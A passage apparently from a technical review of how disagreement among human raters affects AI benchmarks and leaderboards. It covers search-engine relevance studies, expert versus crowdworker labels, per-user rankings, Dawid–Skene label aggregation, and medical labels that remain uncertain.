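The method also needs a short list of options. A five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, and the dataset of news summaries had only eight ratings per item, far too few to estimate how common each set was. The researchers therefore treated ratings of 4 and 5 as positive and the rest as negative. The method doesn't apply to continuous scores. For those, organisers could ask each rater to mark a range of acceptable scores, as Chen and Zhang did.

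The comparison is also difficult because the human shares describe differences between people, while the judge's shares describe differences between runs of one model. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that AI judges' scores varied so much from run to run that in the worst case they were almost arbitrary. If a judge includes "yes" in half its response sets because its output is erratic, it will match a population in which half the people firmly believe that "yes" is reasonable. Organisers could check for this by testing whether the judge's response sets vary more on the items where people's do.

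Raters who can tick several boxes may also do so out of caution, since ticking everything makes it hard to accuse them of error. Guerdan and colleagues advise in their notes that even hasty response sets are a robust basis for choosing a judge, but their proof shows only that the ranking of judges survives when rater error doesn't favour one judge over another. In their simulation, the judges' deviations from the human ratings were random and so unrelated to rater error. Caution is different because it pushes every response set in the same direction.

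In the toxicity example, suppose a quarter of the raters who find only one answer reasonable also tick the other to be safe. The recorded shares rise from 50% to 62.5% for "yes" and from 80% to 85% for "no". A judge that ticks boxes freely, with 70% for "yes" and 90% for "no", now appears closer to the raters than a judge whose response sets match their real views. Asking raters for a one-sentence reason for each tick would discourage these extra ticks, and organisers could later ask them whether they still accept their reasons, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did.

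## Does the ranking of models change when different people supply the labels?

Different raters might produce the same ranking of models even if they disagree about a large share of the items, because their disagreements can cancel out. If a second group of raters changed 20 of a model's results, ten in the model's favor and ten against it, its score would stay the same. People who test search engines have relied on this stability in rankings for decades.

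### The reassuring evidence from search engines

A test collection for search engines consists of a fixed set of documents, search requests, and judgements of which documents are relevant to each request. In the 1990s, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs the TREC workshops on search technology, tested how much it matters who makes the judgements. For each of 48 requests, one primary assessor and two others judged documents independently. NIST then ranked the competing search systems using different combinations of these judgements.

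Voorhees (2000) reported in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* that the rankings of retrieval systems hardly changed when different people judged relevance. A NIST slide gives the average Kendall's tau between rankings as 0.938. With 33 systems, that would mean about 16 of the 528 pairs changed order.

The assessors disagreed a great deal. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) re-analyses the same data and reports that the primary assessor and a second one agreed on only about 30% to 35% of the documents that either called relevant. The rankings could still be stable because a strict assessor lowers every system's score, usually by similar amounts. In the lecture slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees stresses that only the comparison between systems is stable, and that the scores change with the assessor. By the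 same reasoning, a claim that one model beats another is safer than a claim about a model's exact score.

Search has changed since then, and *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a popular collection from 2019. The collection has short passages as documents, four grades of relevance, and 43 requests with no explanation of what the searcher wanted. Eight academics who study search re-judged the passages, with two of them assigned to each request.

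The overlap between the old and new judgements was only 0.15, but the average tau between rankings was 0.88 to 0.90, depending on how the researchers combined the judgements. The four grades partly explain the low overlap. When Parry and colleagues merged them into "relevant" and "not relevant", the overlap rose to between 0.45 and 0.48. Some of the remaining disagreement came from the requests. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both annotators wanted distances or travel times, but only one gave any credit to passages about the cost of the journey.

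Two rankings can have a tau of 0.9 and still look very different to a buyer choosing among the top models, because tau covers every pair of systems, including pairs that nobody would confuse. If a leaderboard has 20 models, reversing the top five and leaving the rest alone changes 10 of the 190 pairs, and tau is still 0.89.

In the 2025 study, older keyword systems mostly kept their ranks. Systems that used large language models, or were trained to imitate them, changed rank the most. One that used GPT-4o to reorder keyword search results dropped significantly under the new judgements. Parry and colleagues suspect that some systems have adapted to the original assessors' interpretations after years of development against the same collection.

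They also treated the new annotators as a search engine, ranking passages by the annotators' average grades and scoring that ranking against the original judgements. The score, nDCG@10, is higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten results, and its maximum is 1. The annotators scored 0.81, give or take about 0.05, and the best systems already scored 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored much higher than the annotators would be better than other people at predicting the original assessors' judgements, which isn't obviously the same as being better at search.

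### Experts and crowdworkers judge the same answers

MultiPref allows a similar test for language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair of AI answers in the dataset, so a researcher can rank the models separately by the crowdworkers' labels and by the experts'. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) did this for the dataset's six models.

The two experts who labeled each item disagreed on 50.1% of items, which makes "the experts' label" hard to define for half the data. Jha's main analysis therefore uses only the 2,885 items, out of 10,461, on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowdworkers' label still differed from the experts' on 23.6% of these items. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4%, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie.

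Yet the two leaderboards ranked all six models in the same order. For MT-Bench, Jha compared labels from the benchmark's authors with labels from the experts they had recruited. On 246 items where the members of each group agreed with one another, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and picked opposite winners on 8.5%, but their rankings of six models were also identical.

With only two raters from each pool, the dataset can't show how much of the 9.2% disagreement between experts and crowdworkers is due to expertise, because two pairs of people from one pool would sometimes disagree too. Suppose all four raters came from the same population and, on every item, 82% of that population preferred the same answer, with no ties. When both pairs were unanimous, they would still name opposite winners about 9% of the time.

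The win rates are better evidence that the pools differ. The six models' win rates shifted by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points between the experts' labels and the crowd's, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Each model appears in roughly 3,500 comparisons, so if raters differed only at random from item to item, the standard deviation would be about one point. The extra variation presumably comes from a difference between the pools, or from a few raters with unusual preferences who labeled many comparisons.

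### Why six models stayed in order

Two neighbouring models swap places if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them and goes the wrong way. Jha puts the standard deviation of that difference at 2.6 points. If the differences follow a bell curve, the chance of a swap is

P(swap) = 1 − Φ(gap / 2.6)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. The closest pair of models on the leaderboard was 0.8 points apart, which gives a 38% chance of a swap. At a gap of 4.3 points, the chance falls to 5%.

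A longer leaderboard has more pairs of adjacent models and, if the distance between the best and worst models stays the same, smaller gaps between them. Jha spreads different numbers of models evenly over the range of win rates in MultiPref, about 20 points, and calculates the chance that changing the pool of labellers changes at least one model's rank. The last column gives the expected tau between the two pools' rankings, calculated for this report under the same assumptions.

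| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that any model moves | Expected tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 | 0.86 |

With ten models, for example, each of the nine neighbouring pairs has just under a 20% chance of swapping, so the chance that no pair swaps is about 0.8⁹, or 13%.

With 20 models, some change in the ranking is almost certain, but tau would still be 0.86, close to the values that search researchers found reassuring. The two literatures disagree less than they seem to. Changing the raters reorders models that were already close but keeps the broad order the same.

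The exact probabilities are less reliable. Jha checked the six-model figure by repeatedly resampling the items in MultiPref, and at least one model changed rank in 28% of the resamples, which matches the 0.28 in the table. But the table's figure is based on equal gaps between adjacent models, and the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. With those gaps, the same formula gives a chance of about 0.6. The 38% for the closest pair alone is already higher than the 28% that is supposed to cover the whole leaderboard.

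Resampling the items keeps the preferences of the two actual pools, under which the order happened to hold, while the formula estimates what would happen with a new pair of pools. The match between their results is therefore largely a coincidence and does little to support the figures for ten or twenty models. Those figures also assume that each model's shift is independent of the others', and they rest on a standard deviation that Jha estimated from six models. Still, some reshuffling seems hard to avoid on a leaderboard with dozens of closely spaced models.

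### Breaking ties, and which pool AI judges resemble

Jha also tried several rules for choosing a label when the two raters in a pool disagree, using the full dataset, where the answers appear as A and B:

| If two raters in a pool differ | Pools give different labels | Pools name opposite winners | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A first, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 1.00 |
| Record a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 1.00 |
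| Choose B first, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 1.00 |
| Choose A first, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 0.47 |
| Leave the item out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 1.00 |

With the same votes, experts and crowdworkers pick opposite winners between 2.5% and 29.8% of the time, depending on the rule for counting split votes. The share is lowest when a split counts as a tie, because a tie has no winner. A figure for how often the two groups disagree therefore means little unless the rule is also given.

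The rule in the fourth row reversed the order of four of the 15 pairs of models and changed the rank of four of the six models. Jha calls this an artefact, because the labels in MultiPref favour B over A by 1.78 to 1 and the mirror-image rule has no such effect. That seems right, but the artefact changed the ranking more than replacing crowdworkers with experts did under any of the other rules.

A stable ranking also doesn't help anyone who uses the labels one at a time, for example to check an AI judge. Jha had three open-weight models judge a sample of the pairs, showing each pair in both orders, and counted the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict both times.

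| AI judge | Agrees with experts | Agrees with crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd. An organiser testing the first judge could report 47% or 54% agreement with people, depending on whom they hired. In Jha's planned main analysis, which uses all the items, the difference is only 2 to 4 points, and for two of the judges it could be zero.

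Nobody knows the cause. Jha first thought that noise in the judges' answers was hiding a larger effect, but withdrew the idea because the more consistent judges leaned less. Another possibility is that developers trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences. The order of the answers mattered more than the pool. Swapping A and B reversed the judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of the items.

### Three raters and a near-tie at the top

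Averaging over items can't remove a rater's consistent preference for one model's style. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) audited their own benchmark in *Two Emojis of Difference*. Eight language models summarised the emotion of each sentence in one to five emojis, and three fluent Bangla speakers rated every model's emojis for 290 sentences on a five-point scale, giving 6,960 ratings.

Gemma 3 ranked first with all three raters' labels included. Leaving out one rater put Claude 3 Haiku first, leaving out another put Mistral Large first and Claude last, and leaving out the third kept Gemma first. The pairwise rank correlations (tau) between the three raters' own rankings of the models were −0.36, 0.00 and 0.07.

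Standard significance tests usually check whether a result would hold for new sentences, and on such a test 19 of the 28 differences between pairs of models were significant. Sadab and Sakhawat also tested whether the differences would hold for new raters, and none was significant.

Much of the problem came from output length, measured in emojis. One rater gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, another gave less than a tenth of a point more, and the third showed no clear preference. The gap between the best and worst models was also about a third of a point. In comparisons between outputs with the same number of emojis, Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from sixth place to first.

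The reliability formula used earlier for essays also applies to models. The error from raters disagreeing about which models are better shrinks only as the number of raters grows, so Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that no number of sentences would make a three-person panel reliable. They estimate that it would take 27 raters to reach a reliability of 0.8. Even 27 may be too few, because the raters' disagreement about the models was larger than the differences between the models' average scores. The data are therefore compatible with the raters having no shared preference among the models.

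Having many voters doesn't make a close ranking stable either. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader on Chatbot Arena. Removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, was enough. They chose the most influential votes they could find, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. But a lead that depends on two votes also depends on who happened to visit the site. MT-Bench's rankings were harder to change, which they attribute to its expert raters and carefully chosen prompts.

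### Younger and older users

The effect of who supplies the labels is clearer in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), which deliberately recruited its raters. In the study, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked to two anonymous models at once, on a topic of their choice, and picked the better one. The study covered 28 models and weighted the results to match census data.

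Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall. But American users aged 18 to 34 preferred Mistral's Magistral Medium. That model came fifth among Americans over 55 and tenth among Britons over 55. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

The 95.6% describes confidence about an average over the population, and more participants could raise it to 99.9% even if young users' preferences stayed the same. The 2.8 places are harder to interpret because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in score could move one of them several places. The groups also chose their own topics, and younger people may have preferred Magistral because they asked about different things.

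### Does each user have a different ranking?

The most extreme version of this approach gives every user a separate leaderboard. Gârbacea and colleagues calculated one for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, and compared it with the overall ranking of 20 models. The average Spearman correlation, which has the same range as Kendall's tau, was 0.43 when they calculated the rankings with Elo and 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model. They conclude that the overall leaderboard is a poor guide for most users, and even "actively misleading".

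These users wrote 59 queries each on average. If each query produced one vote between two of the 20 models, a typical model appeared in only about six of a user's comparisons, and a typical user never compared most of the 190 possible pairs.

To see how much sampling noise this creates, suppose that all users had exactly the same preferences, and that the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. A win rate from six votes has a random error of about 20 points, so the expected correlation between one user's results and the true ones would be roughly

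13 / √(13² + 20²) ≈ 0.54

For a user with only 25 votes, the correlation would be about 0.38. The observed Elo correlation of 0.43 lies between the two figures, so it is about what we'd expect if everyone agreed. The 13-point spread in quality is a guess, and a wider spread would leave more room for real differences between users. But a correlation of 0.43 isn't evidence of different preferences until someone has compared it with the correlation expected if everyone agreed.

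Gârbacea and colleagues don't report such a baseline, although the data would provide one. They could create artificial users, each with 59 votes drawn at random from the whole site, and rank the models from each artificial user's votes. If real users' rankings differed more from the overall ranking than the artificial users' did, that would suggest personal preference.

The Bradley–Terry correlation of 0.04 comes from the same votes as the Elo figure, though it looks like much stronger evidence. If users' preferences were unrelated to the overall ranking, their Elo rankings should also have had a correlation near zero. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths each user's results towards the aggregate, but only a user's own votes change that user's ratings, so nothing pulls them towards the aggregate.

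A more likely explanation is that the Bradley–Terry model gives unreliable estimates with so few votes. It has no finite best-fit score for a language model that has won or lost every comparison. With six comparisons for each of 20 evenly matched models, there is nearly a 50% chance that at least one will win or lose all six, and the chance is higher when some models are much stronger than others. The estimates can also fail if a user's votes never compare models in one group with models in another. These problems may not explain the whole gap between 0.43 and 0.04, but a gap that large between two methods applied to the same votes is a reason to distrust at least one of them.

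There is some separate evidence that individuals differ. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted each user's Elo ratings of the models from the topics and style of their queries, with 35% less error than predicting the average ratings for everyone. But they tested this on only 18 users, and chose the prediction model's design by its performance on those same users. If the effect is real, it may reflect differences in what people ask about more than in what they like.

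Under the assumptions above, a user would need about 63 comparisons per model, or 630 votes in all, for their personal leaderboard to have a correlation of 0.9 with the ranking that unlimited votes would produce. The most active of the 115 users had written 380 queries.

### How many times should a leaderboard ask the same person?

Most leaderboards only need to measure a population's average preference. Collecting one vote each from enough people shows which model wins more votes, but it may not show which model is better on average if some people have stronger preferences than others.

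Suppose that nine users in ten mildly prefer model A, and choose it 60% of the time. The tenth strongly prefers model B, and chooses A only 1% of the time. Model A then gets 54% of the votes. In the Bradley–Terry model, the strength of a preference is the logarithm of the odds, which is 0.41 in favour of A for the first group and 4.60 in favour of B for the second. The average is

0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09

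so B is slightly better on average, although A wins the vote. If each person votes once, these data look exactly like votes from a population in which everyone chooses A 54% of the time.

We can tell the two populations apart by having each person vote twice. If everyone chose A 54% of the time, a person's two votes would match about 50% of the time. In the divided population, they would match about 57% of the time, because the tenth user is so consistent.

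Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many votes are enough. If Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two models, each user has to be able to compare the same two models on the same task a number of times proportional to

log(1/Δ)

They prove that no method can work with fewer repeats in the worst case, and give methods that need only this many. The number of repeats grows logarithmically as the difference between the models, Δ, shrinks, so halving Δ adds only a fixed number. The obvious method, which estimates each person's preference and averages the estimates, can need a number proportional to 1/Δ², so halving Δ quadruples it. This happens because the method limits each estimate to the possible range, which makes the strongest preferences look weaker than they are.

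To prove that some repetition is unavoidable, Aiyer and Shao construct two populations that rank the models in opposite orders but produce the same pattern of votes. With d votes per person, an organiser can learn only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵈ, where p is a person's chance of choosing A. Both populations have the same averages, so adding more users doesn't help.

One of their methods decides at random how often to ask each person, usually stopping early, and needs only a constant number of votes per person on average. In one set of simulations, that average was between 1 and 2.24. Chatbot Arena's data from January 2024 contained 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, but those votes weren't the required repeats because users normally moved on to new prompts and new pairs of models.

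The method doesn't give an individual user a reliable ranking, because it draws only a little information from each person and relies on having many people. It also assumes that repeated votes are independent, but a user may remember the first vote and repeat it. It treats consistency as strength of preference, so a proofreader who always notices a misplaced comma but hardly minds it would count as someone who cares a great deal about commas.

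## How can a hidden correct label be estimated with its uncertainty?

An organiser can believe that every item has one correct label and still doubt that the majority has found it. The votes are then evidence about a hidden label, and approval from a rater who rejects most answers is much stronger evidence than approval from one who approves nearly everything.

The usual way to weigh such votes is the Dawid–Skene model, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. According to *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018), many researchers still treat it as the baseline for newer methods. The model gives each rater a table of error rates and assumes that, given the correct label, the raters' mistakes are independent. If the only labels are "good" and "bad", the table reduces to two numbers, the share of good answers the rater labels "good" and the share of bad answers the rater labels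 "good".

Suppose three raters judge one answer:

| Rater | Passes good answers | Passes bad answers | Vote on this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 5% | Bad |
| Lenient | 95% | 50% | Good |
| Middling | 80% | 20% | Good |

If the answer is good, the chance of these three votes is 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.304. If it is bad, the chance is 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.095. When half of all answers are good, the probability that this one is good, given the votes, is

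0.304 / (0.304 + 0.095) ≈ 0.76

A majority vote records only the label "good". "Good" is also the more likely label under the model, but its posterior probability, meaning its probability after taking the votes into account, is 0.76. That leaves almost one chance in four that the answer is bad.

The strict rater's rejection is weak evidence because that rater also rejects 40% of good answers. Their approval would have raised the probability that the answer is good to 99%. This probability also depends on the share of good answers in the whole set. If only 20% were good, the same three votes would give a probability of 44%, and the model's label would differ from the majority vote.

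### Estimating the error rates without an answer key

Nobody can count a rater's mistakes without knowing the correct labels, and the calculation above needs the error rates to find the labels. Dawid and Skene's solution is to estimate each from the other in turn:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at every label.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and work out each rater's error rates and the overall share of good answers.
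3. Use these figures to calculate the probability that each answer is good.
4. Work out the error rates again, counting each answer in proportion to its probability, and repeat the last two steps until the numbers settle.

In the fourth step, the answer above counts as 0.76 of a good answer and 0.24 of a bad one, both of which the strict rater rejected. The new estimate of how many good answers a rater passes is

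(sum of P(good) over the answers the rater passed) / (sum of P(good) over all the answers the rater judged)

The starting point matters because swapping "good" and "bad" throughout, and reversing every rater's table to match, would leave the model's fit to the votes unchanged. Starting from the majority vote steers the procedure towards the version in which most raters are usually right.

Estimating the hidden label also takes at least three raters. With two raters and two labels, the votes provide only three independent numbers (the shares of good–good, good–bad and bad–good pairs), but the model has five unknowns. Three raters provide seven numbers for seven unknowns.

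### When a plain vote does as well

With the three raters above and even odds, the model and a majority vote choose the same label for all eight possible combinations of votes, so the model only adds a probability. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) establishes conditions under which a simple vote recovers the labels as well as the optimal rule does. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) gives the rule of thumb that voting can work well when most raters are accurate and about equally so.

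Majority voting works badly when a few raters know the answer and the rest are guessing. Suppose there are two possible labels, three experts who are always right, and eight other raters who guess at random. The majority of the 11 is right 86% of the time. The Dawid–Skene model can do better because the experts always agree with one another, while a guesser agrees with any other rater only half the time. Over enough items, the model can use this difference to identify the experts and get nearly every label right. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) proves that when the model's assumptions hold, majority voting can need more data than better methods to reach the same accuracy.

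*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares the two methods in a similar case, with a few experts among spammers, and in one where the vote is more accurate than the model. In the second case, some raters are experts on only one type of item. The model has one table per rater, so it cannot record that someone is good at judging arguments and poor at judging dialogue. It therefore gives these raters most of the weight on every item and mislabels the type they judge poorly.

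Weighting methods cruder than Dawid–Skene may not be worth using. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated annotators sorting products and found that multiplying each vote by a reliability score barely improved on the majority vote, while Dawid–Skene recovered the labels markedly better. The products in this simulation had correct labels to recover, but it is in doubt whether helpfulness has any.

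### Expected credit in place of wins

A benchmark that has calculated a probability of 0.76 can still throw it away by recording "good". Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, keep it. Their method estimates the same kind of error tables, then gives each answer its expected credit:

credit = sum over quality levels of (probability of the level × value of the level)

If a good answer gets 1 point and a bad one gets 0, the answer above gets 0.76. If we add a middle level worth 0.5 points for partly correct answers, an answer that is certain to be partly correct gets 0.5. A model's score is the average number of points its answers get.

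The aim is a ranking that doesn't depend so much on which raters took part. If the middling rater had voted "bad", the majority label would have dropped from 1 to 0, but the expected credit would have dropped from 0.76 to 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues repeatedly left out some of the raters, ranked the models again, and measured how far each model's rank moved. Here is the average standard deviation of a model's rank, so lower is steadier:

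| Dataset | Raters | Systems | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene labels | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 65 | 6 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse in chatbot conversations) | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (factual support in summaries) | 169 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (summaries of medical studies) | 2 | 6 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

STABLEVAL was steadier on MT-Bench, though with all the raters included it ranked the six models in the same order as the vote. ConvAbuse and QAGS each had only two systems with well-separated scores, so there was nothing to improve. On MSLR, STABLEVAL did slightly worse. That dataset has 78 ratings by two annotators, too few people to estimate error rates from their votes alone, so the results depend heavily on the method's starting assumptions.

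Stability is also a modest goal, because a leaderboard can be stable without being accurate, as one in alphabetical order would be. In the researchers' simulations, where they knew the right answers, ordinary Dawid–Skene labels gave the most accurate scores. Even with 40% of the annotators voting adversarially, the ranking accuracy was 98.8% for majority vote and 99.8% for STABLEVAL.

Another problem with the MT-Bench result is that raters chose between two answers, but Bonagiri and colleagues converted each win, tie or loss into "correct", "partly correct" or "incorrect". An answer can beat a weak answer and lose to a strong one. Two raters who compared it with different answers would then seem to disagree about its correctness, and the method might attribute the disagreement to an error by one of them. The order of the models barely changed when the researchers tried other conversions,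 but all of these still treated a win as a property of one answer.

The probabilities may also be too confident. Two MT-Bench labels for the same answer matched only 53% of the time, yet the most likely label for each answer had an average probability of about 93%. About seven votes per answer can justify that confidence if the raters err independently, but if they share biases, their votes partly repeat one another. Suppose the lenient rater in the example passes everything the middling rater passes, plus some other answers. Once the middling rater has voted "good", the lenient rater's vote adds no information, and the correct probability is 0.63 instead of 0.76. Bonagiri and colleagues list shared biases among the cases their method may not handle.

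### Six dermatologists and one photograph

A melanoma, like a collapsed lung, is either present or absent, but a photograph may not show which. *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) works out how much this uncertainty affects the measured accuracy of AI systems that choose among 419 skin conditions.

In their data, each dermatologist gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses, with ties allowed. The standard rule gives a diagnosis 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, and divides the points among ties. For one case, the two leading diagnoses were haemangioma, a growth of blood vessels that the dataset classes as medium risk, and melanoma, a high-risk cancer. The dermatologists' lists produce these points:

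| Dermatologist | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Total | 2.83 | 2.33 |

The benchmark's label is therefore "haemangioma". A system gets credit if the label is among its top three diagnoses, so a system that lists haemangioma and two kinds of mole scores the same as one that lists haemangioma, a mole and melanoma.

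Stutz and colleagues replace the single label with many simulated ones. They draw 1,000 sets of probabilities for the possible diagnoses, all reasonably compatible with the dermatologists' lists. For each set, they take the most probable diagnosis as the label and score the system against it, then average the scores. On this case, the system that omitted melanoma was right in 70% of the draws, and the other system was right in all of them.

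For the boiler emails, the raters split 3–2 in favor of A. In the simplest version of the method, A has the larger share of support in 69% of the draws, so an AI judge that picks A earns 0.69 for the item. If 50 raters had split 30–20, the judge would earn about 0.92. The method also has a setting for how far to trust the raters, and raising it has the same effect as adding raters who split the same way. At unlimited trust, the method reduces to ordinary scoring against a single label.

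For the dermatology data, Stutz and colleagues didn't know the right level of trust, so they tried a range of levels. At a medium level, at least a quarter of the cases had a significantly uncertain label, and a system's accuracy varied by up to 4% between the best and worst draws. Scores against the single label were typically too high. A companion paper, *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), found a larger gap for systems that output a set of possible diagnoses. The researchers used single voted labels to adjust the sets to contain the right diagnosis 72% of the time. The sets fell short of that target by 10% on average when measured against the experts' own annotations.

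The assumptions behind the draws also affect the scores. When the lists were modelled a second way, the first system's score on the example case fell from 70% to 52%, largely because the second method treated ties differently. Stutz and colleagues argue that a benchmark with one label per case also depends on assumptions about its annotators, but unstated ones.

More dermatologists would reduce only some of this uncertainty. With thousands of raters, nearly every draw would put the same answer first, even if 40% of the raters disagreed with it. Stutz and colleagues call the uncertainty that more or better raters can remove "annotation uncertainty". They call the rest, which remains because the photograph doesn't contain the answer, "inherent uncertainty". Two dermatologists who reviewed some of the most uncertain cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive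 images, and only a little to mistakes.

To account for that, the researchers also checked whether a system's top two or three diagnoses matched the panel's. Scores fell sharply, and the ranking of the four systems they tested changed.

### What "expert-level" means on a contested test

Companies like to report that a medical AI performs as well as doctors. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, point out that this is easy to achieve if the doctors disagree enough. They treat an expert's answer as a weighted coin toss. If a share p of similar experts would give the majority answer, then

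expected accuracy of one expert = p

When experts split 60–40 on every case, a typical expert should score about 60% and has almost no chance of getting 80 out of 100. When they split 90–10, a typical expert should score about 90% and has a 99% chance of reaching 80. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions scores about 50%, which is 10 points below the typical expert in the first case and 40 points below in the second.

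The researchers checked this on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists labeled the images by majority vote, and three others read the same images. Where the five were unanimous, the three averaged 95% accuracy, compared with a predicted 100% or so. Where the five split 3–2, the three averaged 63%, compared with a predicted 60% or so. A sixth radiologist would probably dispute some of the unanimous cases, which would explain why accuracy on them was below 100%.

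At spotting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 did much worse than the radiologists on unanimous cases but slightly better on 3–2 cases. The researchers measured this with F1, a score that falls when a reader misses real findings or reports false ones. The radiologists scored 0.98 on unanimous cases, and both AI models trailed by more than 0.22. On 3–2 cases, the radiologists fell to 0.72, while the AI models stayed at about 0.76.

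The mix of clear and contested cases in a test can determine whether an AI seems expert. Suppose a radiologist scores 95% on clear cases and 60% on contested ones, while a weak AI system scores 75% and 60%. If four-fifths of the cases are clear, the radiologist scores 88% overall and the system 72%. If only a fifth are clear, the scores are 67% and 63%, and a small study might well find no significant difference.

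Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This keeps contested items in the evaluation instead of dropping them, but it doesn't show who is right about them. A system that scores 60% on items where annotators split 3–2 might be guessing, or it might be right where the majority is wrong. A system that outscores individual experts on these items may just be better at giving the majority's answer.

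Low scores can also mislead, by making an expert look less reliable than they are. Suppose 1% of X-rays show a condition, and an expert matches the majority 90% of the time. In 1,000 images, the expert finds nine of the ten real cases but also flags 99 of the other 990. That gives an F1 of 0.15, mainly because the condition is rare.

### How confident should a model be when raters split?

Many AI systems attach a confidence to each answer. The confidence is calibrated if about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. Developers often adjust this confidence using labeled examples, whose labels are usually majority votes.

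*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that adjusting a system's confidence to match majority labels can make it less accurate when annotators disagree. In the paper's artificial data, some items had a clear label and others split annotators 70–30. The majority label for a 70–30 item is always the same, so a system adjusted to match it learns to be nearly certain. A standard adjustment cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, but widened it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against the label a random annotator would give.

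Their remedy is to adjust the system to the whole spread of votes. On four datasets, the best version left a gap 55% to 87% smaller than the standard adjustment did. Two of the datasets had real human votes, and for the other two the researchers generated votes from assumed patterns of confusion between diagnoses. For one simple form of the adjustment, keeping one randomly chosen vote per item worked as well as keeping them all. This is plausible because, across many items with a 70–30 split, a random vote goes to the less popular label 30% of the time, and the system needs to learn that rate. The result is useful for an organiser who can afford only one rater per item.

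Tao and colleagues call a random annotator's label the "true label", whereas Dawid and Skene estimate a hidden correct label. Suppose ten raters split 7–3 on an answer. If the answer has one correct label, "good" and "bad" are equally likely beforehand, and each rater is independently right 80% of the time, the odds that the majority is right are 4⁷ to 4³, or 256 to 1, which is a confidence of 99.6%. If the three dissenters have different priorities instead, confidence that the next rater will side with the majority should be about 70%. The ten votes are the same in both cases, so an organiser has to decide whether the system's confidence refers to the correct label or the next rater's label before adjusting it.

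### When the unreliable raters have another standard

Even in medicine, a dissenting expert may not be making a mistake. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses counting plasma cells in bone marrow, which helps doctors diagnose a blood cancer. The cells range continuously from normal to highly abnormal. Gitau argues that when two haematologists disagree about a borderline cell, neither is simply wrong, because they are applying slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down.

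The Dawid–Skene model assumes that all raters are judging by the same standard. Suppose seven raters judge emails, four mainly by firmness and three mainly by friendliness. The two standards conflict on a quarter of the emails, equally often in each direction, and every rater applies their own standard correctly 98% of the time. Fitting the model will normally give the larger group's verdicts as the correct labels, with an estimated accuracy of about 98% for the four raters and only about 75% for the other three.

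When the groups split 4–3 on an email, the model estimates odds of more than 200,000 to 1 in favour of the four. The model is most misleading here, because neither group is wrong on these emails. A majority vote picks the same label, but if the count is kept, it shows that the vote was close.

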